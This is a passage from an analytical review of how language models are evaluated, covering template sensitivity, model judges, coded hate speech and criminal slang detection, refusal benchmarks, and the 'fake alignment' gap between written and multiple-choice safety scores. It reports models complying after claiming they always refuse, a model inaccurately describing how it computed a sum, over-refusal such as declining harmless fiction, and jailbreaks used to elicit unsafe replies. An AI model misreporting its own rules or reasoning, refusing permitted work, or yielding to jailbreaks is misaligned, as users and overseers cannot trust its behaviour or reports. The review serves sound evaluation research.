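| OpenbookQA | Multiple choice | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Open-ended | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Open-ended | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With automatic scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

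On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the automatic scoring compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge marked answers that the model had written. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model write rather than from more flexible marking. NarrativeQA is better evidence about the effect of marking, because the models wrote their answers in both conditions and the automatic method counted shared words. On MATH, a program already recognized equivalent expressions, so the judge had little to improve.

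Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. Human markers checked 50 questions from each benchmark, each answered under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same mark every time. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Marks differ much less often between two templates than across all 12, because a model has fewer chances to change its result. On ARC-Challenge, the markers' agreement statistic (0.77) and an accuracy of about 90% imply that two randomly chosen templates would disagree on about 4% of questions. On GPQA Diamond, they would disagree on at most about 16%.

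The models in the potemkin experiments mislabelled more than a quarter of the examples of concepts they had defined correctly. The models and questions were different from those Hua and colleagues used, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so many errors. Flexible marking matters more for free-text explanations and would not have helped much here, because a "yes" that should have been "no" is wrong however generous the marker. Hua and colleagues make a good case that models are steadier across templates than people had thought, but they kept the task the same throughout, so their results don't show that models are consistent across tasks.

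### How steady the judges are

A model judge is only an improvement if its own verdicts don't depend on the wording of its instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this with 25 judges and 880 items that people had already labelled. They put each item to a judge four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. They then subtracted the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across wordings, so that ordinary randomness would not count as sensitivity to wording. These are the average losses, after the researchers set aside judges that were too inconsistent on identical prompts:

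| What the judge decided | Possible answers | Agreement lost by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which response people preferred | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | 3.4 points |

Models from the same company tend to behave alike. After allowing for this, the researchers could show that the loss exceeded two points, their threshold for practical importance, only for coherence and truth.

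Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. This is a reason to distrust explanation scores from judges that rate answers from 1 to 5, as the judge of the Egyptian idioms did. A right-or-wrong verdict is probably steadier, especially if the judge can compare the explanation with a correct one. The judges in *JudgeSense* had no reference answer when they decided whether a statement was true. Hua and colleagues' judge had one, and replacing that judge with a different model barely changed the scores on ARC-Challenge.

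The measure of lost agreement can make a noisy judge look better than it is. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that a judge gives each label under one wording, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities under the other, the expected loss is:

loss = ½ × [(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …]

A judge that always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other has a loss of 1. If it instead answers "yes" 60% of the time to the first wording and 40% to the second, its loss is only ½ × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04, even though its usual verdict still changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw a similar drop with Claude Haiku 4.5 when they ran it through an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches and gave no control over randomness. Its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. Its measured sensitivity to wording also fell, from 20.6 points to 12.4, although it had become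 a less reliable judge.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, which the researchers withdrew, the test itself created a gap. One of the two instructions for judging facts reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that answered both correctly appeared to contradict itself. This raised the measured inconsistency of every judge.

### Demands that hide an ability

A test with clear wording and fair marking can still require abilities besides the knowledge it targets. These auxiliary task demands are easiest to study in grammar. To test whether a model knows that "The keys to the cabinet" takes a plural verb, a tester can compare the probabilities the model gives to "is" and "are" as the next word, or ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Answering the question requires the same knowledge, plus the ability to understand the question and report the answer.

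In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy compared the probabilities that six now-obsolete models assigned to text with the models' answers to questions. The probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as the answers. The two methods agreed less as the questions moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge being tested.

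People make grammatical mistakes that they can correct if they have more time, but the linguist Roni Katzir argues that more time doesn't help a language model, so its mistakes show a lack of competence. This argument is much less convincing now that models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed rules much better in its reasoning mode than in its chat mode.

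Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that extra task demands would hurt weak models most, as they do young children. They tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters on puzzles, number patterns, word prediction and grammar. The puzzles were questions such as how much a coat costs if a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. (The answer is $1.50, but $3 is tempting.) For the puzzles, Hu and Frank either had the models write an answer, which they treated as the more demanding version, or compared the probabilities the models gave to the right answer and the tempting one. The gap between the more and less demanding versions was significantly smaller for larger models in every area except the puzzles.

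Lucky guesses could produce part of this pattern. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Suppose a weak model knows 10% of the answers. It writes 10% correctly, but when it chooses between two options, guessing raises its score to 55%, a gap of 2.4. A strong model that knows 80% of the answers writes 80% correctly and chooses 90% correctly, a gap of 0.8. The strong model's gap is a third as large, although neither model has trouble with either format. This objection doesn't apply to the grammar task, in which guessing would score 50% with both methods, or to word prediction. The gap also shrank in those tasks, so they are better evidence that auxiliary demands lower small models' scores more.

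Asking newer models for a judgement can work better than measuring the probabilities they assign to sentences. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis. If a pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else, it "only serves drinks at the BAR", but it doesn't follow that it "only serves DRINKS at the bar", since it may serve food there too. Comparing the two sentences' probabilities gave above-chance results for every model and was the better method for small ones. But the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when they saw both sentences and chose between them.

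Pasternak suggests that models rarely emphasize words without a reason in the prompt, so the probabilities of emphasized sentences are a poor measure of the models' competence with emphasis. To test this, Pasternak replaced capitals and italics with random symbols around the word, which models would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell with both methods, but proportionally more when Pasternak compared probabilities. Comparing probabilities therefore has an auxiliary demand of its own, because the result depends on how likely the sentence's style is, as well as its meaning.

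*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested whether models infer from "the movie is good" that the movie is not excellent. Scores from asking the models and from comparing the probabilities they gave each answer were only weakly correlated, typically at 0.10 to 0.25, in older Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models. Asking usually gave higher scores, but the design may have favoured it. The expected answer contains the extra word "not", which lowers its total probability. In the printed prompts with two options, the expected answer always comes first, so a model that preferred option 1 would seem to have drawn the inference.

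No format is always less demanding. Hu and Frank treat choosing an answer as easier than producing one, but some models in the arithmetic experiments solved a problem and then chose the wrong option. To show that a demand is auxiliary, a tester has to change it while keeping the required knowledge the same. Asking for the wrong explanation of an Egyptian idiom instead of the right one changed the demand in this way.

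### Knowing how and knowing that

Better tests can't settle whether everyone who can explain a concept can classify examples of it. In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something does not consist of knowing facts or rules about it. If acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, consulting the rule would be another act that a person could do well or badly. Doing it well would mean consulting a further rule, and so on without end. At some point, a person has to be able to apply a rule without consulting another one.

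A model may know that a threat expresses an intention to harm somebody, but this definition doesn't explain how to recognize that intention in "keep talking and you'll sleep with the fishes". Similarly, a medical student can define a fracture but fail to find one on an X-ray.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against Ryle in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way is a way to ride one. But they would not deny that the student who can define a fracture still has something to learn. Explaining is also a skill, and it may be the only thing missing in a six-year-old who understands an idiom but can't explain it.

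People, too, can succeed at one of recognition, recall and use while failing at another. Hu and Frank cite research in which babies of six to nine months, who could not yet talk, looked towards objects that somebody named. Adults usually recognize many more words of a foreign language than they can recall when speaking it. But in experiments that the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson published in 1973, people failed to recognize words they had recently studied, yet could recall them when given a suitable cue.

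A common reply is that the gaps in people are more regular. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that a person's abilities to do a task, explain it and find mistakes in it are noticeably but imperfectly correlated. They also argue that the principles people give in an explanation normally guide what they do. They expect these connections to be weaker in language models, whose abilities may depend on separate mechanisms.

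The reply is partly right. Children generally understand a form before they can produce it, so a teacher doesn't take a child's silence as proof of ignorance. With models, the gap is harder to predict. Depending on the model and the task, they have recognized answers they could not produce, produced answers they then rejected, and stated rules they did not follow. But the size of the difference between people and models is unknown, because neither the potemkin experiments nor *The Generative AI Paradox* tested the same people on both kinds of task. Researchers could fairly easily give a few hundred people the same definitions and examples as the models and calculate kappa for both groups.

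### Looking for one concept inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model, which computes with long lists of numbers called vectors. If the model used one stored concept in every task format, researchers should be able to find a vector for it in each format, and changing that vector should change the answers in all of them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge that many different inputs activate, and argues that forming a single representation like this, one that affects the model's output, is a model's equivalent of conceptual understanding. The argument would be stronger if the same representation also served different tasks, since the example only involves different inputs about one thing.

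In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared three question formats by giving four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models examples of seven simple relations, such as opposites and plurals. The examples were written as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, or multiple-choice questions. The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

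They looked for attention heads that affect the answer. They scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the relation was no longer clear, copied in one head's activity from intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. Adding up the outputs of the most effective heads gives a function vector. They also looked for heads whose activity was similar whenever two prompts involved the same relation, even if their formats differed. Adding up the outputs of those heads gives a concept vector.

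Function vectors for the same relation had almost nothing in common between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that function vectors for different relations clustered together in multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors were much more stable across formats, but they came from different heads. In each of the four models, the 20 most effective heads and the 20 that best tracked the relation had at most four in common.

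To see what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". On its own, the model gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added a vector for opposites. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
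|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | The start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions mostly made the model more likely to write the bracket before an answer letter. The concept vector from the same questions made it more likely to give the opposite of "salty".

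These models therefore have something like a concept of opposites that is independent of format, but it is not the main source of their answers. The researchers selected the concept vectors for their stability, so that stability is not surprising, but the effect on "salty" is an independent test. The vectors had little effect unless the prompt already involved the relation, and they may belong to a backup mechanism that the model seldom needs. The experiment also covered only simple relations between words and did not require the models to explain anything.

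Even the way a prompt presents a task can affect which components a model uses. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks such as naming a country's capital, either by showing examples or by giving an instruction. They then identified the 20 most influential attention heads for each method. The two sets shared only 4 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. This overlap is still more than chance would predict, since two random sets of 20 from the roughly 1,000 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would usually have none in common.

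Two correct answers can also come from different mechanisms. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was around 92, another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens. Both the answer and the method it described were correct, but the model had not used that method. Consistent success on both tasks would not have revealed the mismatch.

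A model can give a wrong answer even when it contains a working mechanism for the task. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When the experimenters amplified the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. Queloz and Beckmann think something similar may have happened when GPT-4o tried to rhyme "out" with "soft". GPT-4o's answers can't show whether the mechanism for choosing a rhyme was missing, inactive, misapplied or outweighed.

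Finding knowledge inside a model doesn't guarantee that anyone can make the model use it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four methods for correcting a model's errors in a safety-critical task by working on its internal representations. The methods could not correct the errors, even though the representations were nearly perfect. A hospital or moderation team that relied on such a model would still get wrong answers, so how much its hidden knowledge should count depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

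### What would tell the accounts apart

Each explanation of a gap between explaining and classifying makes different predictions:

| Explanation of the gap | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Faulty wording or marking | The gap shrinks when people mark the answers and the tester averages over many wordings. |
| An auxiliary demand | The gap shrinks in an easier format, and the harder format also causes errors on concepts the model clearly has. |
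| A recited definition | The gap remains in easier formats, and the model fails simple questions about its own definition. |
| Separate abilities | Each ability is steady across wordings, but teaching the model the concept in one task doesn't improve the other. |

Letting a model reason before it answers is useful in practice, but it is a poor way to tell whether a gap comes from the model or from the test. Even if the model's abilities to explain a definition and to apply it are separate, it could write out the definition and then apply it step by step. That would close the gap, just as removing an auxiliary demand from the test would.

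Teaching a model something new would be more informative. A tester could invent a verse form whose lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables and train one copy of a model on many paraphrases of the definition, without any example poems. A second copy would learn from poems labelled as correct or incorrect, without a definition. Both copies would then label new poems without reasoning first, and answer simple questions such as which line is the longest.

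If the copy trained on definitions labels the poems correctly, its knowledge of the definition has carried over to labeling. If it can repeat the definition but doesn't know that the middle line is the longest, it has only memorized the words. If it can answer questions like which line is longest but mislabels the poems, the interpretation depends on whether the other copy can label new poems. If the other copy also fails, the obstacle is probably counting syllables, which is an auxiliary demand. If it succeeds, the model can learn to recognize the form, but learning the definition wasn't enough for that.

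The tester could also ask the copy trained on poems to define the form. Sherburn and colleagues ran a version of this half of the experiment with GPT-3, which could not state the rules it had learned to apply. Running both this half and the half that starts from definitions with a current model would show whether knowledge transfers more easily in one direction than the other.

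## Recognising harmful language and acting on it

A chatbot that deals with harmful language needs at least four abilities. It has to explain why a phrase is harmful, detect the phrase in a message, label a request as harmful or harmless, and respond suitably. Suppose a user writes, "My ex is due in court on Friday. Write him a text saying he'll sleep with the fishes if he turns up." In this invented case, a model could fail at any one of the four and still manage the others:

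| Ability | How a model could fail at it alone |
|---|---|
| Explaining | It declines to write the threat, but explains the idiom as a threat to sink the man's boat. |
| Detecting | It would decline this request, but when it screens the man's messages it passes "hope you like fishes, you'll be sleeping with them" as a joke. |
| Labelling | It declines to write the text, but answers "harmless" when somebody asks it to label the request. |
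| Responding | It labels the request harmful, then writes the text anyway. |

A model can also be too cautious, for example by refusing to write the line for a novelist's gangster. None of the experiments described here tested all four abilities on the same phrases, so the evidence comes from comparisons of two or three abilities at a time.

### Knowing a code and spotting it

A dog whistle is an expression that sounds harmless to most people but has a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. "Cosmopolitan", for example, means worldly to most listeners and Jewish to some antisemites. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) collected 340 dog whistles and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about what each one meant. With a bare prompt, GPT-3 gave the covert meaning 8.5% of the time. When the prompt defined dog whistles and used the word "secretly", it did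 so 54.3% of the time, but a moderator reading a stranger's message gets no such hints. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning of 80.3% of the terms in response to at least one of the 12 prompts, so it could explain many more dog whistles than it did with the bare prompt.

Mendelsohn and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a few real texts and asked it to identify the dog whistle in each. It found "cosmopolitan elite" and "inner city" and explained both correctly. It missed "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like "Sieg Heil", but still answered that the text signalled white supremacy, giving a made-up reason. Every text contained a dog whistle and the prompt implied that it did, so the test couldn't show whether GPT-4 would report dog whistles in texts that had none.

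Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, used 50 sentences with a dog whistle and 50 without, half of which contained a dog-whistle word in its innocent sense. A model had to decide whether a dog whistle was present, pick it out and define it. The accuracy scores are hard to interpret because a correct "no" seems to count as a success at all three steps, so a model that always answered "no" would score 50% for defining dog whistles. A second published score, F1, ignores correct "no" answers. If t is the number of coded sentences a model got right and e is its total number of errors, then:

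F1 = 2t / (2t + e)

GPT-4 had an accuracy of 85% on the first step, which means 15 errors, and an F1 of 0.857, which gives t ≈ 45. The same calculation gives these approximate counts out of 50 coded sentences:

| | Noticed a dog whistle | Picked out the right term | Defined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 45 | 19 | 13 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 46 | 31 | 27 |
| Gemini, with examples | 50 | 39 | 37 |
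| Paid online workers | 31 | 13 | 11 |

Finding the dog whistle was the main difficulty. Once Gemini had the right term, it could nearly always define it. Without examples, GPT-4 detected a dog whistle in 45 sentences but identified the right term in only 19. Kruk and colleagues observed that models often pointed to other provocative wording instead, so a correct "yes" may have been a reaction to the sentence's tone. The workers chose terms and definitions from lists, which probably made their task easier than the models'.

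GPT-4 detected coded language much better when it was given the coded meaning. It received a term, its coded meaning and ten sentences, and had to find the sentences that used the term in that sense. When Kruk and colleagues kept only the answers that stayed the same over repeated runs, GPT-4 was right about up to 96.2% of the sentences it marked as coded, but it missed more coded sentences. They then ran the method on Reddit comments and speeches in Congress. In a hand check of 400 sentences it had marked as coded, 85.3% were correctly marked. Most of the clear mistakes were sentences in which people referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it, such as a congresswoman's objection that the campaign against terrorism was turning into a war on Islam.

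### Codes in reviews and social media posts

Codes can also hide a complaint about dinner. Some Chinese-speaking customers write Google Maps reviews that look positive or meaningless but contain a warning. "Newspaper eat", for example, translates two syllables, *bao chi*, that sound like a fast pronunciation of *bu hao chi*, "not tasty". Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded, and had models detect the codes. In a separate task, the models predicted how many stars the reviewer had given. The table shows F1 for detection, where 1 is perfect, and the average squared error in stars:

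| Model | Detection | Error, uncoded reviews | Error, coded reviews | Error, coded reviews after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.27 |

DeepSeek was the best detector but made larger errors than Gemini and GPT-5-mini when predicting ratings from coded reviews. Replacing the codes with their meanings removed most of GPT-5-mini's extra error but none of DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's extra error must have had another cause.

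Newer models are also better at telling whether a post contains coded language than at identifying the coded expressions. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained coded language. When the prompt described 11 ways to hide meaning, the models classified 83–84% of the posts correctly but found only 59–66% of the coded expressions. Without the description, GPT-5.4's classification accuracy fell from 84% to 79%, and the share of expressions it found fell from 62% to 48%. The models differed more on Chinese text. With the description, Sonnet correctly classified 81% of 800 reviews from Wan and colleagues' dataset, GPT-5.4 70% and DeepSeek 63%.

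People use the same coding methods to discuss sensitive subjects safely and to get abuse past a filter, so a coded post isn't necessarily harmful. For example, a writer might put "deew" next to a left-pointing arrow so that readers reverse it to get "weed". Firoozfar and colleagues point out that a moderator who recognises this trick learns how the writer hid the word, but not why. They therefore argue that their detector could screen posts for further review but could not justify automatic enforcement.

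### Slang from cybercrime chats

"Sleep with the fishes" has a dictionary entry, but much criminal slang does not. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, studied 100 difficult messages from Discord chats related to cybercrime. In 73 of them, at least one term had a meaning that was missing from Wiktionary. Three graduate students and two open-weight models wrote out what each message meant, and other students compared their interpretations with an agreed one. This table shows the number of full matches out of 100, averaged over the three students in the first row:

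| | Message alone | With 40 surrounding messages | With the full chat history and web searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 41 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 58 | – |

The comparison is unfair to people. One of the researchers picked the messages because they looked difficult, which probably made them harder for people than for models. The students also wrote in Japanese about mostly English slang. The same three students produced the agreed interpretations, and they had used a language model as well as web searches in the last condition, so the model's output may have influenced some of those interpretations.

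The errors are more useful than the comparison. In one message, the model took "cheese pizza", a code for child sexual abuse material, to mean pizza. In another, it connected "djs", which meant the department store David Jones, with discounts. Literal misreadings like the first are dangerous in moderation because they are fluent and make a serious crime look like small talk. The students sometimes recognised that a conversation was about crime without knowing what the key term meant, so they would have labelled the conversation correctly but failed to explain it.

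### Whose definition of toxic

One dataset may count any disruptive behaviour in a game as toxic, while another requires an attack on a protected group. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. They also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition.

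This is an unusually direct test of whether skill at explaining predicts skill at classifying. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.41 with a sixth dataset included and after adjusting for differences between the datasets. Similarity therefore accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The analysis did not control for general ability, so the correlation could arise because stronger models both write better explanations and label more accurately.

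Supplying the dataset's own definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%, although it changed 11.3% of the labels. With two labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so in 1,000 texts the definition corrected about 65 errors and created about 48. Across all the prompts that Casanova and colleagues tried, some of which apparently used another dataset's definition, the models corrected 34.8% of their original errors. They corrected 20.8% of the errors they had made with more than 90% confidence.

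A narrow definition borrowed from another dataset made the models label too few texts toxic, by 12.1 percentage points, and a broad one made them label too many, by 13.1 points. But their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, so a platform could not use it to detect that a model was applying the wrong policy.

Accuracy is not a good guide here either. About 24% of the texts in the five datasets are toxic, so a model that always answered "not toxic" would be right about 76% of the time if the samples kept those proportions. This may be why one narrow borrowed definition scored 82.6%, slightly better than the correct ones.

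### Refusing a request and judging the reply

Declining a harmful request does not require a model to judge anyone else's text. Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024), in *SG-Bench*, put 1,442 malicious queries to 13 models that are now old. In one test, each model simply answered the query. In another, it chose the better of two replies, one that refused and one that complied. In a third, it saw a single reply and judged whether it was safe. The table gives the percentage of failures:

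| Model | Gave a harmful answer | Chose the wrong reply | Misjudged a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| ChatGPT | 0.0 | 20.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.4 | 31.6 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.1 | 66.1 | 43.0 |

ChatGPT answered every direct query safely, but when it had to choose between two replies, it chose the harmful one for one query in five. Random guessing would fail half of the time on the second and third tests, and Llama-3-8B did worse than that when choosing between replies. Mou and colleagues' printed template puts the harmless reply first. If every question kept that order, position bias could explain some of the failures.

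When the models chose between replies, refusals to do the task accounted for 13.9 points of Llama-2-13B's 31.6% failure rate but only 0.2 points of ChatGPT's 20.5%, so almost all of ChatGPT's failures were wrong choices. Asking for an explanation first raised ChatGPT's failure rate at judging single replies from 10.6% to 21.8% and left GPT-4's almost unchanged.

The zeros in the first column don't by themselves show that a model responds suitably, because a model that refused everything would get the same score. The test also has to include harmless requests.

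### Stated rules and actual behaviour

A user might ask a chatbot what it will refuse to do and rely on the answer. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested how reliable such answers are. Four models answered five questions about their policy on each of 45 kinds of request, such as when they would refuse and whether the wording mattered. A model judge sorted the policies into four types:

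- **Absolute:** the model always refuses.
- **Conditional:** it refuses unless the request meets stated conditions.
- **Adaptive:** both the conditions and the framing of the request matter.
- **Opaque:** the policy is too vague to test.

Mittal then sent the models requests in new conversations and collected 47,496 results. The consistency score is the share of scored requests on which a model did what its stated rule predicted, averaged over the kinds of request.

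| Model | Absolute rules | Opaque rules | Consistency on absolute rules | Overall consistency | Original harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 56% |

In most of the 14,072 mismatches, a model complied after stating that it would always refuse. Complying isn't always bad behaviour. DeepSeek's stated rule was to refuse all religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. The post was harmless, so the mistake was in the rule. o4-mini wouldn't state its rule on some subjects. When asked for its policy on hate speech, it replied only that it couldn't share that.

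The scoring rewards refusal more than self-knowledge. For every testable type of rule, it counted refusal as the consistent response to every original request in the main benchmark, so a model that refused everything would score as perfectly consistent on those requests. The refusal rate also fell when the requests were reworded, from 67% to 23% for GPT-4.1 and from 94% to 75% for o4-mini.

The reworded requests do not seem to have counted equally for all types of rule. GPT-4.1 had adaptive rules for 32 kinds of request, which covered about 320 original requests and 6,400 reworded ones, but these produced only about 113 mismatches. Its consistency score of 0.64 for adaptive rules would give about that number from the original requests alone. GPT-4.1 therefore probably had an easier test than DeepSeek and Llama, which stated mostly absolute rules. Its lead was much smaller on absolute rules.

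DeepSeek-V3.1 was both the judge and one of the four models, although a second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 86.7% of its decisions about rule types. Mittal ran the models through Microsoft's Azure service, which blocked at least one request before o4-mini could answer. Mittal counted such blocks as refusals, so the filter may account for some of o4-mini's consistency.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

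When a model declines a request and then labels it harmless, the apparent contradiction may arise because the model uses different internal information for each task. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in the chat-trained versions of three small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

They recorded the vector that represents the model's internal state at two points. The first was the last token of the user's request. The second came slightly later, after the formatting markers that follow a request and just before the reply. At each point, they averaged the vectors for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it accepted. They then placed other requests by comparing their vectors with the two averages:

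score = similarity to refused harmful requests − similarity to accepted harmless requests

The model accepted some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. At the end of these requests, its internal representations grouped on average by whether the request was harmful. Just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama-2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

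Zhao and colleagues then changed the vectors to see whether this affected the answers. They calculated a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, and extracted a refusal direction from the later point. Adding either direction to a harmless request could make the model refuse it, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore attached a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model should answer no for "how to kill the lights in my room?". Adding the harmfulness direction pushed it towards yes, while adding the refusal direction tended to leave the answer at no.

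That last "no" could be a refusal to help rather than a judgement that the request is harmless. The change to "yes" is better evidence, because a general push to refuse would not produce it. These models, at least, could refuse a novelist's request that they register as harmless, or write a real threat even though they register it as harmful.

### A chat model as a moderator

A moderator has to read and label threats that a chatbot should decline to write. In Kruk and colleagues' sorting task, Gemini's interface blocked some sentences containing words such as "groomers", and Mixtral replied that it could not address some of its task. A platform should count these non-answers as errors and send the messages to a person, because these messages are often the ones that most need checking.

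Harmful codes may also be far rarer on a platform than in a test. Wan and colleagues found codes in only 0.35% of 5,391 ordinary restaurant reviews, compared with 11.6% of their full dataset. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79% of the coded reviews in the test, and 77% of the reviews it flagged were coded. If the test covered the full dataset, DeepSeek flagged about 3% of the uncoded reviews. At these rates, in 100,000 ordinary reviews it would find about 277 of the 350 coded ones and wrongly flag about 3,100 others, so only one flag in 12 would be correct. The real share of correct flags may be higher, because the researchers had searched for reviews that resembled coded ones, and these probably caused many of the false alarms. Still, a platform should test a moderator on a random sample of its own messages before letting it remove anything.

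The moderator will also need help with codes it hasn't learned. GPT-4 sorted dog whistles well when it had their covert meanings, and people who know a community can supply and update these meanings. The test should also include messages that quote or criticise a code.

A high moderation score is poor evidence that a model will behave safely as a chatbot. All 13 models in SG-Bench gave harmful answers to fewer than 3% of the direct queries, but their failure rates at judging replies ranged from 8% to 50%, so how well a model judged made little difference to how it answered. The queries were blunt, and a harder test might have shown a closer link. To find out whether its chatbot will write threats, a company has to ask it for threats, as well as for harmless text that uses the same words, such as gangster dialogue, and have people read the replies.

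## How the answer format changes a safety score

Chatbots from around 2023 looked much safer when they wrote their answers than when they chose them from a list. In *Fake Alignment*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) compared existing test results and found that common models averaged 94.94% on open-ended safety test sets and 78.3% on multiple-choice ones. The sets contained different questions, and the multiple-choice ones might have been harder, so the researchers built matched items to check.

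### One safety question in two formats

Their safety test covered fairness, harm to individuals, legality, privacy and civic virtue. Judging by the published percentages, each topic had 15 questions. One was "Can you insult Millennials for me?" In the open-ended version, the model replied freely and GPT-4 judged whether the reply contained anything harmful. In the multiple-choice version, the model chose between a safe reply, usually a refusal written by a model such as GPT-3.5, and an unsafe one. The researchers got the unsafe replies by using jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. As a control, they also asked the models 100 science questions in both formats.

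Across 14 models, the average safety score was 95% for writing and 51% for choosing. On the science questions it was 82% and 76%. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Safety, wrote | Safety, chose | Science, wrote | Science, chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100 | 96 | 95 | 90 |
| Claude | 99 | 85 | 96 | 89 |
| Qwen-14B | 99 | 69 | 88 | 86 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 100 | 45 | 84 | 66 |
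| MOSS-SFT | 95 | 11 | 58 | 52 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between written and multiple-choice safety scores, which they call "fake alignment", to training rather than deliberate deception. A model learns many skills from its initial training text, including how to answer multiple-choice questions, but its later safety training covers far fewer kinds of task. It may therefore learn what a safe reply sounds like without learning what makes a reply safe. To test this, they trained two models on the safe replies to the same questions. Both then wrote a safe answer every time, but ChatGLM2's multiple-choice score rose only from 17% to 29%, and MOSS's fell from 11% to 7%.

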